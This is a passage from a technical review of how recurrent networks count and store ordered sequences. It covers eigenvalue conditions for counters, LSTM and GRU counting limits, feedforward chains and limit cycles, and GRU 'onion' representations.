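$$\lambda_b^{\,k}\,(c + d\,\lambda_a^{\,n})$$

Here $\lambda_a$ and $\lambda_b$ are the two eigenvalues, $d$ is a constant, and $c$ is how far the attractor for a lies from the saddle along that direction.

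- The attractor must lie on the saddle's stable direction, which makes $c$ zero. Otherwise $c$ outweighs $d\lambda_a^n$ in long strings, and the network predicts the end after the same number of b's whatever $n$ is.
- The eigenvalues must be reciprocals, so that $\lambda_a\lambda_b = 1$. The displacement after $n$ b's is then $d$ for every $n$, and a fixed decision boundary can detect the end of the string.

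In the network that reached $n = 16$, the product of the eigenvalues was 1.03. Wiles trained another network that reached $n = 25$, where the product was 0.98. These deviations from 1 compound, so on the longest string each network processed correctly, the final displacement was off by a factor of about 1.66 in the first and 0.58 in the second. The oscillation makes such errors easier to tolerate, because the second-to-last b leaves the state on the opposite side of the saddle, well away from the boundary.

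This mismatch probably limited the networks more than numerical precision did. At a contraction of 0.71 per symbol, double precision would be enough for about 100 a's. Wiles and Elman also extended their network's range to $n = 85$ by slightly adjusting the recurrent weights by hand.

Two more networks in Rodriguez's report moved the state steadily in one direction for a and another for b. They reached only $n = 8$ and $n = 7$, and the products of their eigenvalues were about 0.34 and 0.31. The linear account can't explain even these counts with a mismatch that large, so the networks' counting must depend on the nonlinear dynamics further from the fixed points.

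Bodén and Blair (2003), in *Learning the Dynamics of Embedded Clauses*, tested the two conditions on a larger sample of networks, in which the input multiplies the state so that each symbol has its own recurrent weights. About 80% of the successful networks counted by oscillation. In a sample of 60, the eigenvalues averaged −0.68 and −1.42, with an average product of 0.96, and the attractor for *a* lay almost exactly on the saddle's stable direction. All 60 could do the task up to $n = 10$, so the sample shows that successful oscillating networks meet the conditions, but not how often unsuccessful networks also meet them.

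In about 15% of the successful networks, the state instead spiralled in towards a fixed point during the a's and spiralled out in the opposite direction during the b's. The eigenvalues were complex, and the rotation angles for the two symbols differed by only 0.03 radians on average.

A network can also hold one count while it makes another. Rodriguez and Wiles trained five-unit networks on strings of the form $a^n b^m B^m A^n$, where the b's and B's have to match before the A's begin. In their best network, the state after the last B still depended slightly on the number of a's, and the A's expanded this small difference. No single unit stored the number. The network handled nine a's with nine b's, although the training strings with nine a's had at most three b's. However, it made errors on 28 of the 68 strings in its training set.

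### Why an LSTM can add and a GRU can't

*On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2018) compares architectures under realistic conditions, with limited precision and one update per input symbol. An LSTM can use one entry of its memory cell as the additive counter, adding 1 or −1 while the forget and input gates are fully open. These settings are easy to maintain because they lie at the limits of the gates and of tanh, where small changes in a unit's input barely affect its output.

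A GRU's update gate controls both how much of the old value the network keeps and how much it adds, so the network can keep an old value entirely only by adding nothing. Its state also always stays between −1 and 1. Weiss and colleagues note that a GRU could instead divide a value by a constant at each symbol, but that its gates can't multiply the value by that constant to reverse the division. But with the update and reset gates fully open, a GRU becomes a plain tanh network, so it could in principle expand the state through its recurrent weights, as the two-unit networks did.

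Networks with the ReLU function, which replaces negative values with zero, can also add without limit. Each counter needs two units, one for a's and one for b's, which the classifier compares. Weiss and colleagues note that these networks are notoriously hard to train because their gradients tend to explode.

A tanh network that stored the count in binary, using the signs of several units as digits, would need few units and little precision. Weiss and colleagues prove that a single-layer plain RNN can't do this with three or more digits if one symbol raises the count and another lowers it. At a count of 1, the raising symbol must lead to 010 and the lowering symbol to 000, so the raising symbol must give the middle unit a higher input than the lowering symbol does. At a count of 3, they must lead to 100 and 010, so the raising symbol must give the same unit a lower input. Both can't be true,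 because in a plain RNN the difference between the two symbols' inputs to a unit is the same at every count.

*On the Computational Power of RNNs* (2019) proves that simple RNNs with finite precision, including ReLU networks, recognise exactly the languages that finite automata recognise. The apparent contradiction with Weiss and colleagues comes from different definitions of finite precision. The 2019 proof allows only finitely many values, while Weiss and colleagues let a counter's value grow indefinitely. Under the stricter definition, an LSTM can't count forever either. A 32-bit cell stops at $2^{24}$, about 16.8 million, where adding 1 no longer changes the stored number. In practice, the networks differ in how far they can count at a given precision.

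### What training finds

Weiss and colleagues trained LSTMs and GRUs with 10 hidden units until they classified a held-out set perfectly, then looked for the lengths at which they failed:

| Language | Longest $n$ in training | LSTM | GRU |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a^n b^n$ | 100 | Correct up to $n = 256$ | Wrongly accepts one extra b for $n$ above 38 |
| $a^n b^n c^n$ | 50 | Correct up to $n = 100$ | Wrongly accepts $a^9 b^{10} c^{12}$ |

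The LSTMs had learned visible counters, with one cell entry rising and falling for $a^n b^n$ and two for $a^n b^n c^n$. However, their gates weren't fully saturated, so the counts were inexact. Weiss and colleagues give the example of a cell that rises by 0.99 for each a and falls by 0.98 for each b, which would be off by half a count after about 50 pairs. The trained LSTM must have been more accurate, but its count still drifted until it rejected $a^n b^n$ and accepted $a^n b^{n+1}$.

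An architecture that can represent a counter can therefore still learn a flawed one, and the contraction–expansion solution is even harder to learn and keep. After two million training inputs, four of Wiles and Elman's 20 networks predicted correctly up to $n = 12$ and one up to $n = 18$. After three million, none was correct beyond $n = 11$, and many predicted the symbol they had just read. Only about 150 of Bodén and Blair's 1,200 training runs succeeded at any point. This fragility makes sense if the two eigenvalues have to stay matched, since even a 3% mismatch becomes serious after about a dozen pairs.

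Later work supports the idea that LSTMs count additively. *LSTM Networks Can Perform Dynamic Counting* (2019) reports that LSTMs with a single hidden unit learned to process balanced parentheses with perfect accuracy and generalised to sequences far longer than those in training.

### Counting in cycles

Some tasks need only a count modulo $k$, which returns to 0 after every $k$ steps. Parity is the case $k = 2$. The network's state can move around a closed cycle, so it needs neither unlimited range nor unlimited precision, and a finite automaton is enough for these tasks.

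This kind of counting has become a standard test for state-space models, whose recurrence is linear in the state. A linear system can count modulo $k$ by rotating its state by 1/$k$ of a full turn, which requires a complex eigenvalue of size 1, or an eigenvalue of −1 for parity. *Refit the Probe* (2026) cites a 2025 result by Grazzi and colleagues that linear RNNs with only positive eigenvalues can't solve parity. Allowing negative eigenvalues lets two such architectures, Mamba and DeltaNet, solve it. Mamba-3 uses complex-valued updates for the same purpose. *Bridging Expressivity and Scalability with Adaptive Unitary SSMs* (2025) argues that counting modulo $k$ also lets these models approximate languages no finite automaton can recognise.

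Experiments with trained models show how large the gap can be. *On the Expressiveness and Length Generalization of Selective State-Space Models* (2024) trained several architectures on strings of up to 40 symbols. On an arithmetic task, the best of 96 Mamba runs fell below 99% accuracy at length 22, well within the training range. *Length Generalization with Log-Depth Recurrent Units* (2026) reports these average scores for four recurrent architectures, two of them (Gated DeltaNet and S5) linear in the state:

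| Task | Plain RNN | LSTM | Gated DeltaNet | S5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 100% | 100% | 53% | 50% |
| Position on a cycle | 100% | 60% | 26% | 23% |

A low score here could mean that the model couldn't represent the solution or that training failed to find it. Telling these apart would require knowing which eigenvalues each model allowed. The plain RNN also outperformed the LSTM on the cycle task. This doesn't contradict Weiss and colleagues' ranking, which puts the LSTM higher, because that ranking concerns unbounded counting. A cycle needs only a few distinct regions of state space, which tanh units can provide.

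Several cycles combined can count much further than any one alone. Cycles of length 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13 have only 39 positions in total, but their combination of positions first repeats after $3 \times 5 \times 7 \times 11 \times 13 = 15{,}015$ steps. *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound* (2026) uses bounded clocks with these cycle lengths in machines that reverse or duplicate strings. After training on strings of at most 40 symbols, five of the six machines were correct on every sampled input up to length 15,015. The clock lengths appear to be built in, so this is good evidence that a bounded state can count to large numbers, but not that ordinary training would discover such a code.

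### What a count leaves out

A count records how many symbols have arrived but not their order. Weiss and colleagues illustrate this limit with a machine that has $k$ counters and $|Q|$ other states. After $n$ symbols it can be in at most $|Q|(2n+1)^k$ configurations, while there are $2^n$ strings of a's and b's. With two counters, ten states and 20 symbols, that is 16,810 configurations for 1,048,576 strings, so some different strings must leave the machine in the same configuration, and it can't check whether the second half of a string mirrors the first. The LSTMs that learned balanced parentheses likewise failed with two kinds of bracket, which a network can match only by storing the order in which they opened.

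A contracting state can store order if each symbol pulls it towards a different point. Bodén and Blair describe a construction by Siegelmann and Sontag that stores a sequence of binary symbols $s_1, s_2, \dots$ in a single number:

$$z = \sum_i \frac{2s_i + 1}{4^i}$$

For each new symbol, the network divides the existing number by 4 and adds 1/4 or 3/4, so the most recent symbol can be read from the first base-4 digit. Precision again limits how many symbols can be stored, and Weiss and colleagues estimate that a 32-bit number can hold about 15.

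## How is an ordered sequence held and replayed?

A single base-4 number can hold a list in order, but each new symbol shrinks the contributions of the older ones to a quarter of their size. A network with more dimensions can instead give each symbol its own place in the state and shift all the symbols by one place at every step. Because the stored symbols keep moving, a search for fixed points may find nothing that corresponds to this memory.

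### Two networks with three slots

A shift register with three slots has the update

$$(s_1, s_2, s_3) \to (x, s_1, s_2)$$

The input $x$ goes into the first slot, the other items each move one slot along, and the last one drops out. After A, B and C, the state is (C, B, A). If the readout reads the third slot, the network outputs A. If no further input arrives, it then outputs B, then C, then nothing.

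Without input, each step multiplies the state by

$$S = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The network holds three items and keeps each for three steps, even though all three eigenvalues of $S$ are 0. This memory can't be inferred from the eigenvalues alone, since a mode with eigenvalue 0 vanishes in one step. The usual analysis writes the state as a sum of eigenvectors that grow or shrink independently, which is impossible here because the only eigenvector of $S$ lies along the third slot.

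A matrix $W$ is normal if $WW^\top = W^\top W$, or equivalently, if it has a full set of mutually perpendicular eigenvectors. If $W$ is normal, each step multiplies the length of the state by at most the magnitude of the largest eigenvalue. A non-normal matrix can exceed this limit because activity in one direction can feed another. For example, if the register's connections have strength 2, an item grows from 1 to 2 to 4 before it vanishes, even though all the eigenvalues are 0.

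The eigenvalues of a non-normal matrix can also change a great deal when its weights barely change. In a register with 64 slots, adding a connection of strength 0.001 from the last slot back to the first moves every eigenvalue from 0 to a magnitude of 0.90. The network's behavior hardly changes, because an item that leaves the last slot returns at a thousandth of its strength. The same change to a normal matrix would leave every eigenvalue within 0.001 of an original one.

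Raising that returning connection to 1 turns the register into a cyclic permutation. With three slots and no input, the update is

$$(s_1, s_2, s_3) \to (s_3, s_1, s_2)$$

The state (C, B, A) becomes (A, C, B), then (B, A, C), then (C, B, A) again, so the third slot repeats A, B, C indefinitely. This matrix is normal, and its eigenvalues, 1 and about $-0.5 \pm 0.87i$, all have magnitude 1. The drawback is that if a fourth symbol D is loaded as A returns to the first slot, the two are added together.

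### Feedforward chains hidden in recurrent weights

A network can work like a shift register even if all its units connect to each other. Take two units with the weights

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The first unit excites both units and the second inhibits both. A state of $(1, -1)$ becomes $(2, 2)$ and then $(0, 0)$. The difference between the units' activities drives their sum, which drives nothing, so the network is a chain with two stages.

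The Schur decomposition finds such chains. It writes $W = QTQ^\top$, where the columns of $Q$ are perpendicular directions and $T$ is upper triangular. (With real numbers, each complex pair of eigenvalues takes up a 2 × 2 block on the diagonal.) The diagonal of $T$ holds the eigenvalues, and the entries above it are one-way connections between directions. *Extracting functionally feedforward networks from a population of spiking neurons* measures how much of a matrix is feedforward as

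$$f = \frac{\sum_{ij}|T_{ij}|^2 - \sum_a|\lambda_a|^2}{\sum_{ij}|T_{ij}|^2}$$

This gives 1 for the shift register and the two-unit network, and 0 for the cyclic permutation.

Goldman (2009), in *Memory without Feedback in a Neural Network*, used chains of this kind to challenge the view that short-term memory needs positive feedback. He showed that activity passing through a chain of network states can hold a memory, both in purely feedforward networks and in recurrent networks that function in a feedforward way.

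The simplest version is a chain of $N$ leaky stages, each with time constant $\tau$:

$$\tau \dot a_i = -a_i + a_{i-1}$$

If a pulse sets the first stage to 1, stage $i$ responds with

$$a_i(t) = \frac{(t/\tau)^{i-1}}{(i-1)!}\,e^{-t/\tau}$$

which peaks at $(i-1)\tau$. Every eigenvalue is $-1/\tau$, yet the sum of all the stages stays close to 1 until about $N\tau$. With 20 stages and a time constant of 0.1 seconds, the sum is 0.997 after 1 second, 0.47 after 2 seconds and 0.02 after 3 seconds. A single stage would be down to 0.00005 after 1 second.

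Because each pulse adds a constant amount to the sum for a while, the chain can also integrate. Goldman's abstract *Integration as sequence detection in a feedforward neural integrator* (2007) reports nearly perfect integration over a period of order $N\tau$. Changing the readout weights changes the response. The 2009 paper reports that such networks can reproduce time-varying firing patterns from working-memory tasks that attractor models don't easily reproduce.

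A chain without feedback still needs tuning. If every connection has strength $w$ instead of 1, the sum changes as $e^{(w-1)t/\tau}$, as it would in a single unit with feedback $w$. In the example above, the sum after 1 second is about 0.6 for $w = 0.95$ and 1.6 for $w = 1.05$. Unlike in the single unit, the growth stops when the activity reaches the end of the chain. Goldman proposes in the abstract that neurons could tune the weights by scaling them until their average activity reaches a target.

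Leaky stages also blur the order of events. The response of stage 20 has a standard deviation of about 0.45 seconds, so the responses to two symbols that arrive 0.1 seconds apart overlap heavily at that stage. A readout can still separate them if there is no noise, but noise soon makes this impractical. The shift register avoids this blurring because each step copies the whole item and leaves nothing behind.

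### Noise and amplification in a chain

Suppose that each stage of a ten-stage register receives independent noise of variance $\sigma^2$ at every step. With connections of strength 1, an item that enters at size 1 reaches the last stage with noise of variance $10\sigma^2$. With connections of strength 2, the item grows to 512. Noise added early grows with it, but noise added later is amplified less, so the variance relative to the item's squared size is only $1.33\sigma^2$. Amplification therefore protects the item from noise but makes activity very strong.

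But if the item has to end at size 1, it must enter the amplifying chain at size 1/512. The noise variance at the end is then about $350{,}000\sigma^2$, because noise from the first step grows as much as the item does.

In *Efficiency and Robustness Partition the Solution Space for Memory in Recurrent Networks*, Qian and Pehlevan (2026) optimized linear networks to reproduce a single value after a delay. Penalizing large weights produced one slow, persistent mode, much like a line attractor. Penalizing activity produced a long amplifying chain with some feedback, in which activity stays low until shortly before the output is due. The networks with the least activity were the most sensitive to noise.

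Saturating units can remove some noise at every stage. Toyoizumi analysed a chain of layers in which every unit receives input from the whole previous layer. The memory lifetime of $N$ such units can grow as $N/\log N$, compared with an earlier estimate of $\sqrt N$ that assumed a small gain. For 10,000 units, ignoring constant factors, that is about 1,100 steps instead of 100.

### Rings of saturating units

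Saturation also solves the loading problem of the cyclic permutation. If $P$ is the permutation matrix, the network

$$h_t = \tanh(1.5\,P h_{t-1} + u_t)$$

is the one-unit flip-flop repeated three times, except that each bit moves to the next slot at every step. Small errors in a stored bit therefore shrink, and an input of 2 or −2 to the first slot overwrites whatever bit returns there, so a fourth symbol replaces the oldest one.

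The ring stores eight lists of three bits. The lists +++ and −−− are fixed points. The other six belong to two limit cycles, one that rotates through ++−, −++ and +−+, and one with the signs reversed. Each of these six lists is identified by its cycle and its position on that cycle. A standard fixed-point search would find only +++, −−− and the unstable state at 0, so it would miss these six lists. Searching for states that repeat after three steps would find all eight.

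Networks can also hold order in ordinary attractors. The match-to-sample networks that Chotibut and colleagues describe do this with their four final states. But an attractor only holds a list, so to replay it the network needs a mechanism that moves its state through the symbols one by one.

### Slow points or limit cycles in a delayed response

A network can use a limit cycle even when nothing in its task is periodic. In *Dynamical phases of short-term memory mechanisms in RNNs*, Kurtkaya, Dinc and colleagues (2025) trained more than 35,000 networks, most of them on a delayed-response task. One of two cues appears for 30 milliseconds, the output must stay at zero during a delay, and the network must then report the cue for 50 milliseconds. In one version the trial ends there, and in another the output must return to zero for a further period.

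The mechanisms were worked out on a simpler task, in which a network starts in a given state and has to delay its response. The recurrent weight matrix was restricted to rank 2, so two variables describe the essential dynamics and a two-dimensional plot shows the whole flow field. Some networks passed through slow points during the delay and then settled at a fixed point. Others followed a limit cycle and responded on one part of the loop. In both types, units became active one after another during the trial. If the simulation continued past the end of the trial, the limit-cycle networks repeated the sequence, while the slow-point networks stayed at the fixed point.

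The conditions of training influenced which mechanism appeared:

- Long delays favoured limit cycles, and slow points were more common with short delays.
- For a given delay, high learning rates favoured limit cycles and low ones favoured slow points.
- When the output had to return to zero after the response, the large study found limit cycles almost exclusively.

During training, one network switched from a line of slow points to a limit cycle. Kurtkaya and colleagues' simple models suggest that limit cycles tolerate higher learning rates when delays are long. Long delays are also harder to learn in general. The group's fitted scaling law implies that doubling the delay cuts the highest workable learning rate to about a fifth, or about a third in the version with the return to zero.

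The large study ran each successful network past the end of the trial and measured the standard deviation of its firing rates over a window as long as the trial. It classified the network as a limit cycle if the standard deviation was at least 0.1, without searching for fixed points or cycles. This test could count a slowly fading oscillation as a limit cycle and miss a very small cycle.

A network's behaviour after the trial also may not reveal what held the memory during it. *Short term memory by transient oscillatory dynamics in recurrent neural networks* (2020) describes networks trained to compare two signals. Their activity slowed during the delay as it passed near slow points, and converged to a limit cycle only much later. Kurtkaya and colleagues' rule would probably label such a network a limit cycle, although the slow points held the memory for as long as the task required.

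### Removing couplings in a copy task

Dräger (2026), in *Task-Restricted Symmetries in Recurrent Weight Space*, trained plain tanh networks to copy lists of eight symbols. Each symbol was a vector of eight entries, each 1 or −1. After the list, the input was zero and the network had to reproduce the list. Dräger scored the sign of every entry over the next 128 symbols, or sixteen passes through the list. Random guessing would score 50%.

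The main example is a network of 72 units that started from an orthogonal matrix, so all its eigenvalues initially had size 1. Dräger divided the Schur directions of the trained matrix into a leading group, with eigenvalues at least 0.9 times the size of the largest, and a remainder. The leading group had 64 directions, the number needed for eight rotating slots with eight entries each. This match suggests that the network uses such slots, but Dräger didn't test whether particular directions hold particular symbols. Rotating slots would also place the leading eigenvalues near eight angles 45 degrees apart, which would be easy to check.

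Dräger then set groups of one-way couplings to zero, reassembled the matrix, and tested the network without retraining anything:

| Couplings removed | Replay accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Within the remainder | 100% |
| Within the leading group | 87.6% |
| From the remainder into the leading group | 63.9% |
| All three kinds | 62.4% |

A plausible reason for the large drop to 63.9% is that symbols enter the network partly through the remainder, and cutting the couplings stops that part from reaching the leading group. In a linear network with this structure, the leading group sends nothing back to the remainder, and anything that arrives in the remainder lasts only if it passes into the leading group. The network's tanh function mixes the two groups, though, so this linear account is at best approximate.

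Removing the couplings within the remainder may have been harmless because there was little to remove. The remainder has eight directions and at most 28 one-way couplings among them, compared with 512 from the remainder into the leading group. *Neural dynamics outside task-coding dimensions drive decision trajectories through transient amplification* points out that the Schur decomposition isn't unique, since reordering the directions changes the couplings. This affects the results for couplings within a group, but the couplings from the remainder into the leading group depend only on how the directions are divided. Dräger got the same pattern with thresholds of 0.85 and 0.95.

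A second 72-unit network also copied the lists perfectly. Removing one-way couplings had no effect on it, because its parametrization kept the recurrent matrix normal throughout training and left essentially none to remove. Replaying a list therefore doesn't require a non-normal matrix, even though another trained network depended on non-normal couplings.

Dräger repeated the ablations on three other tasks, using three 64-unit networks for each. The error is a fraction of the target's variance, so always outputting the mean would give an error of 1.

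| Task | Error before | Increase without couplings within the remainder | Increase without couplings into the leading group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-bit flip-flop | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Sine wave | 0.004 | 2.08 | 1.73 |
| Context-dependent integration | 0.010 | 0.94 | 0.37 |

Producing a sine wave therefore required couplings that the copying network could lose. Dräger acknowledges that an ablation may be harmless only because the activity never enters the directions involved, and these experiments can't rule that out.

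### Telling the mechanisms apart

All of these mechanisms can produce the same output during a trial. They differ in how much they can hold, for how long, and how they respond to disturbances:

| Mechanism | Capacity | Delay | Noise | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable states | One attractor for each possible list | Unlimited | Small errors vanish, large ones select another list | After a small push, the state returns to the same point |
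| Slow points | As many values as the drift leaves distinguishable | Limited by the drift speed | Errors along the slow directions accumulate | A push along the slow directions persists, and a long run shows drift |
| Limit cycles | The number of cycles times the distinguishable positions on each | Unlimited | The state returns to the loop, but timing errors can persist | The activity repeats after the trial, and a push along the loop shifts its timing |
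| Feedforward chain | At most one number per stage | About one step or time constant per stage | Depends on amplification and saturation | Silencing a stage briefly erases the items there, and nothing remains after the last stage |
| Rotating slots | One item per slot | Unlimited if nothing leaks | Errors accumulate in linear slots and shrink in saturating ones | Exchanging two slots' contents exchanges the items in the replay |

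The categories overlap. The saturating ring, for example, is both a set of rotating slots and a set of limit cycles. Cutting the connection from its last slot back to its first would turn it into a shift register, which replays a list once and stops.

Trained networks sometimes combine mechanisms. *Slow manifolds in recurrent networks encode working memory efficiently and robustly* (2021) trained networks on a working-memory task and found some with a fixed point for each memory, some with memories along slow paths to a single fixed point, some with limit cycles, and some with both a fixed point and a limit cycle. Noise caused errors by carrying the state into the wrong basin of attraction in networks with several fixed points, and by pushing it off the correct slow path in networks with one.

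Testing for slots is harder when each slot is spread over many units, because silencing one unit disturbs several items. In a linear network with readout vector $c$, the output $k$ steps from now is $c^\top W^k h$, so perturbing the hidden state $h$ along $(W^\top)^k c$ changes that output most. For the three-slot register with its readout on the third slot, the directions for $k = 0, 1, 2$ correspond to the third, second and first slots. For a tanh network, the product of the Jacobians along the trajectory replaces $W^k$.

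The largest principal components can miss these directions, as they missed the modifier plane in the sentiment network. In Qian and Pehlevan's low-activity networks, the early stages of the chain accounted for little of the variance, but perturbing them changed the eventual output the most.

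## Is every stored item a direction in state space?

A shift register gives each stored symbol its own slot, so one symbol can change without affecting the others. A list stored as a base-4 number has no slots, and only the size of a symbol's contribution to the number shows its position in the list.

Most research on how networks represent information assumes that each item has something like its own slot. According to the linear representation hypothesis, networks encode concepts as directions in activation space, which for a recurrent network is the state space. For example, a network might use a direction $v$ to represent the fact that the first symbol is b. It would then add a multiple of $v$ to its state whenever the first symbol is b, and a linear readout could detect this.

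In *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Lewis Smith (2024) distinguishes two versions of the hypothesis that features are directions, where a feature is any property or intermediate quantity that the network uses. In the weak version some or many features are directions, and in the strong version all or the vast majority are. Smith considers the weak version well supported and the strong one much more speculative. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) makes the same distinction and adds that evidence that one feature is linear doesn't justify claiming that another is. Examples therefore can't establish the strong version, but a single clear counterexample refutes it if it covers all features and not just the vast majority.

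There are reasons to expect stored items to be directions. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) points out that networks consist largely of linear operations (plus constants), which can manipulate directions with little distortion. A recurrent network also usually has a linear readout, so each item has to be linearly readable when the network outputs it, though not necessarily before then.

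### Looking for slots

Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, trained GRUs to repeat lists of up to nine symbols, chosen at random from 30. After a marker, the network had to output the list in order, receiving each output symbol as its next input. They trained five networks at each of six sizes. The 48-unit networks repeated 95% of new lists perfectly and the 64-unit networks 97%, while the larger ones made almost no errors.

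Csordás and colleagues tested three hypotheses about how the hidden state at the end of the list stores the list's symbols. For each hypothesis, they changed this state and checked whether the network then output the list that the hypothesis predicted.

They first supposed that each position has its own subspace (the space spanned by a set of directions), like a slot. Suppose the network reads (c, d, a) in one run and (b, a, c) in another. Copying the first position's part of the second state into the first state should make the network output (b, d, a). Since nobody knows in advance which directions belong to which position, they trained a rotation $R$ of the state and assigned each rotated dimension to at most one position, leaving the GRU's weights alone. The new state is

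$$h' = R^\top\left[A_k \odot R h^{\text{source}} + (1 - A_k) \odot R h^{\text{base}}\right]$$

where $A_k$ is 1 for the dimensions assigned to position $k$ and 0 for the others.

The second hypothesis was that each pair of neighbouring symbols, or bigram, has its own subspace. This would suit a network that receives its own output as input, because after outputting d it could use the pair that begins with d to produce the next symbol. For a list such as (d, a, d, b), where d begins two pairs, the network would need some additional mechanism to select the right one.

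The third hypothesis was that the network encodes position by magnitude. The table gives the accuracy of each intervention:

| Intervention | 48 units | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position subspaces | 0% | 0% | 1% | 18% | 91% | 100% |
| Bigram subspaces | 1% | 1% | 54% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Magnitude | 83% | 87% | 89% | 91% | 95% | 94% |

The largest networks have a subspace for each position. Their bigram results add little, because any network that passes the position test also passes the bigram test. At 256 units, bigrams explain the network much better than positions do. Neither explains the networks of the two smallest sizes, although these networks can do the task.

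### Storing order as magnitude

The update gates, which control how much of a new symbol enters each unit, explain how the small networks behave. In a 64-unit network, all the gates close gradually and together, whereas in a 1,024-unit network, individual gates shut sharply at different positions, and each unit then keeps its value.

A simplified GRU shows what this does. Suppose that every unit has the same gate value $z_t$, and that the candidate state is just a fixed vector $u_t$ for the new symbol. The update is then $h_t = (1 - z_t)h_{t-1} + z_t u_t$. If the gates take the values 1/2, 1/9 and 1/37, the state after three symbols is

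$$h_3 = \tfrac{16}{37}u_1 + \tfrac{4}{37}u_2 + \tfrac{1}{37}u_3$$

Each symbol contributes a quarter as much as the one before it. All three can use the same directions because the size of each contribution shows that symbol's place in the order.

Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation, because the network has to remove the outer layer to reach the next one. For a worked example, let a = (1, 0, 0), b = (0, 1, 0) and c = (0, 0, 1), and let the first three positions have scales of 1, 1/4 and 1/16. The list (b, a, a) becomes

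$$b + \tfrac14 a + \tfrac1{16}a = (0.3125,\ 1,\ 0)$$

To repeat the list, the network does the following:

1. The second entry is the largest, so output b. Subtract b, leaving (0.3125, 0, 0).
2. The first entry is now the largest, so output a. Subtract a/4, leaving (0.0625, 0, 0).
3. Output a again and subtract a/16, leaving zero.

The symbol that the network has just output determines what it must subtract, so receiving that symbol as input helps. The network also has to keep track of its position to subtract the right amount.

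If the first symbol has scale 1 and each later scale is $\gamma$ times the previous one, the later symbols can add at most $\gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots$ to any entry. For any finite list, this sum is below 1 when $\gamma$ is at most 1/2, so the first symbol always has the largest entry. At $\gamma = 0.6$, the list $(b, a, a, a)$ becomes $(1.176, 1, 0)$, and the network wrongly outputs $a$ before $b$. For lists of nine symbols, the largest $\gamma$ that guarantees the correct first output is about 0.501. A toy model that Csordás and colleagues built with $\gamma = 0.4$ learned the task perfectly in all five training runs, although only its symbol vectors and readout were trainable.

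Numerical precision also limits the list's length. With $\gamma = 0.4$, the ninth symbol enters at a scale of about 0.0007. Csordás and colleagues found that GRUs easily learned onion representations even in a 16-bit format whose numbers are 0.008 apart just above 1. They suggest that the network stores redundant copies in many units and combines them.

A smaller example shows why this code isn't linear. With two symbols and the same scale of 1/4, there are four lists of length two:

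| List | State |
|---|---|
| (a, a) | (1.25, 0) |
| (a, b) | (1, 0.25) |
| (b, a) | (0.25, 1) |
| (b, b) | (0, 1.25) |

The states for the four lists aa, ab, ba and bb lie on a straight line. A linear readout can divide this line at only one place. That is enough to identify the first symbol, because the two lists that start with a are at one end. The second symbol alternates between a and b along the line, so no linear readout can recover it. After the network subtracts the first symbol's contribution from the state, a linear readout can recover the second.

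### Editing and reading the list

To replace the symbol at position $j$, Csordás and colleagues subtracted the old symbol and added the new one, both at that position's scale:

$$h' = h + s_j \odot (e_{\text{new}} - e_{\text{old}}), \qquad s_j = g\gamma^j + \beta j + b$$

Here $e$ is a learned vector for each symbol, and $g$, $\gamma$, $\beta$ and $b$ are learned vectors with one entry per unit. In the worked example, changing the second symbol from a to c adds (c − a)/4 to the state. The state becomes (0.0625, 1, 0.25), which the network decodes as (b, c, a).

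This intervention worked 87% of the time in 64-unit networks. When Csordás and colleagues fixed $\gamma$ and $\beta$ at 1, accuracy fell to 21%. With these values the scale can still change linearly with position, so the fall suggests that the exponential decay itself matters.

They also trained separate decoders, or probes, to recover the list from the final state of the 64-unit networks. Of the probes that predicted every position at once, a linear one recovered 1% of lists and a multilayer network 4%. A GRU that produced the symbols in order recovered 25% without seeing its earlier outputs and 98% when it saw them. A probe that repeatedly identified the strongest symbol and subtracted it recovered 97%.

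Csordás and colleagues conclude that an onion representation can't be decoded without feeding back each decoded symbol. This is too strong, because a deep enough network could carry out the subtractions internally. The experiment shows that the simpler probes they trained didn't learn to do this. A researcher who had used only those probes might have concluded that the state contained almost none of the list.

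### How good is the evidence for onions?

The onion intervention's success doesn't by itself show that a network uses an onion. The intervention worked 94% of the time in the 1,024-unit networks, which have separate position subspaces. It also worked 98% of the time in 1,024-unit networks that received no feedback while repeating the list, although Csordás and colleagues say that networks without feedback can't learn onions. They suggest that it succeeds in large networks because the gates start open and then close in order, and the formula can approximate this pattern with a different decay rate for each unit.

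Separate decay rates also blur the distinction between magnitude and direction, because a symbol's position then affects both. If two units have decay rates of 1/2 and 1/4, the symbol (1, 1) becomes (1/2, 1/4) at the second position and (1/4, 1/16) at the third. In the pure onion of the worked example, only the magnitude changes.

The case for onions in small networks therefore depends on the failure of the linear methods. The best evidence that this failure is meaningful comes from the 64-unit networks without feedback, where the bigram intervention worked 95% of the time and the onion intervention only 41%. This shows that the search can find bigram subspaces in a network this small when they exist. It is less clear that it can find position subspaces, since the position intervention worked only 37% of the time in those networks.

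The position test is also harder than the others because it replaces about half of the positions at once, while the bigram and onion tests replace one symbol at a time. A fairer comparison for the 64-unit networks is therefore between onions (87%) and bigrams (1%).

Csordás and colleagues attribute the onions to a shortage of space. A linear code must distinguish 30 symbols at nine positions, or 270 combinations (the paper says 300, which would fit ten positions), while an onion needs only 30 directions. But 64 dimensions can hold more than 64 distinguishable directions if they don't have to be perpendicular. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) describes this idea, called superposition, as the hypothesis that linear representation lets a network store many more features than it has neurons.

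The 64-unit networks without feedback also solved the task perfectly, mostly using bigrams. Lack of space can't be the whole explanation at that size, so feedback must matter too. But the 48-unit networks without feedback performed poorly, which supports the idea that space becomes a problem in smaller networks.

An onion is also a very specialised memory. A network can easily use it to repeat a list forwards or backwards, but can't read the sixth symbol without first dealing with the larger ones. Csordás and colleagues expect that LSTMs could benefit from the same code. They also suggest that similar codes might exist in large language models, which have to fit a huge number of features into a relatively small vector. They tested only GRUs, although *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* describes them as testing small language models too.

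### What counts as linear?

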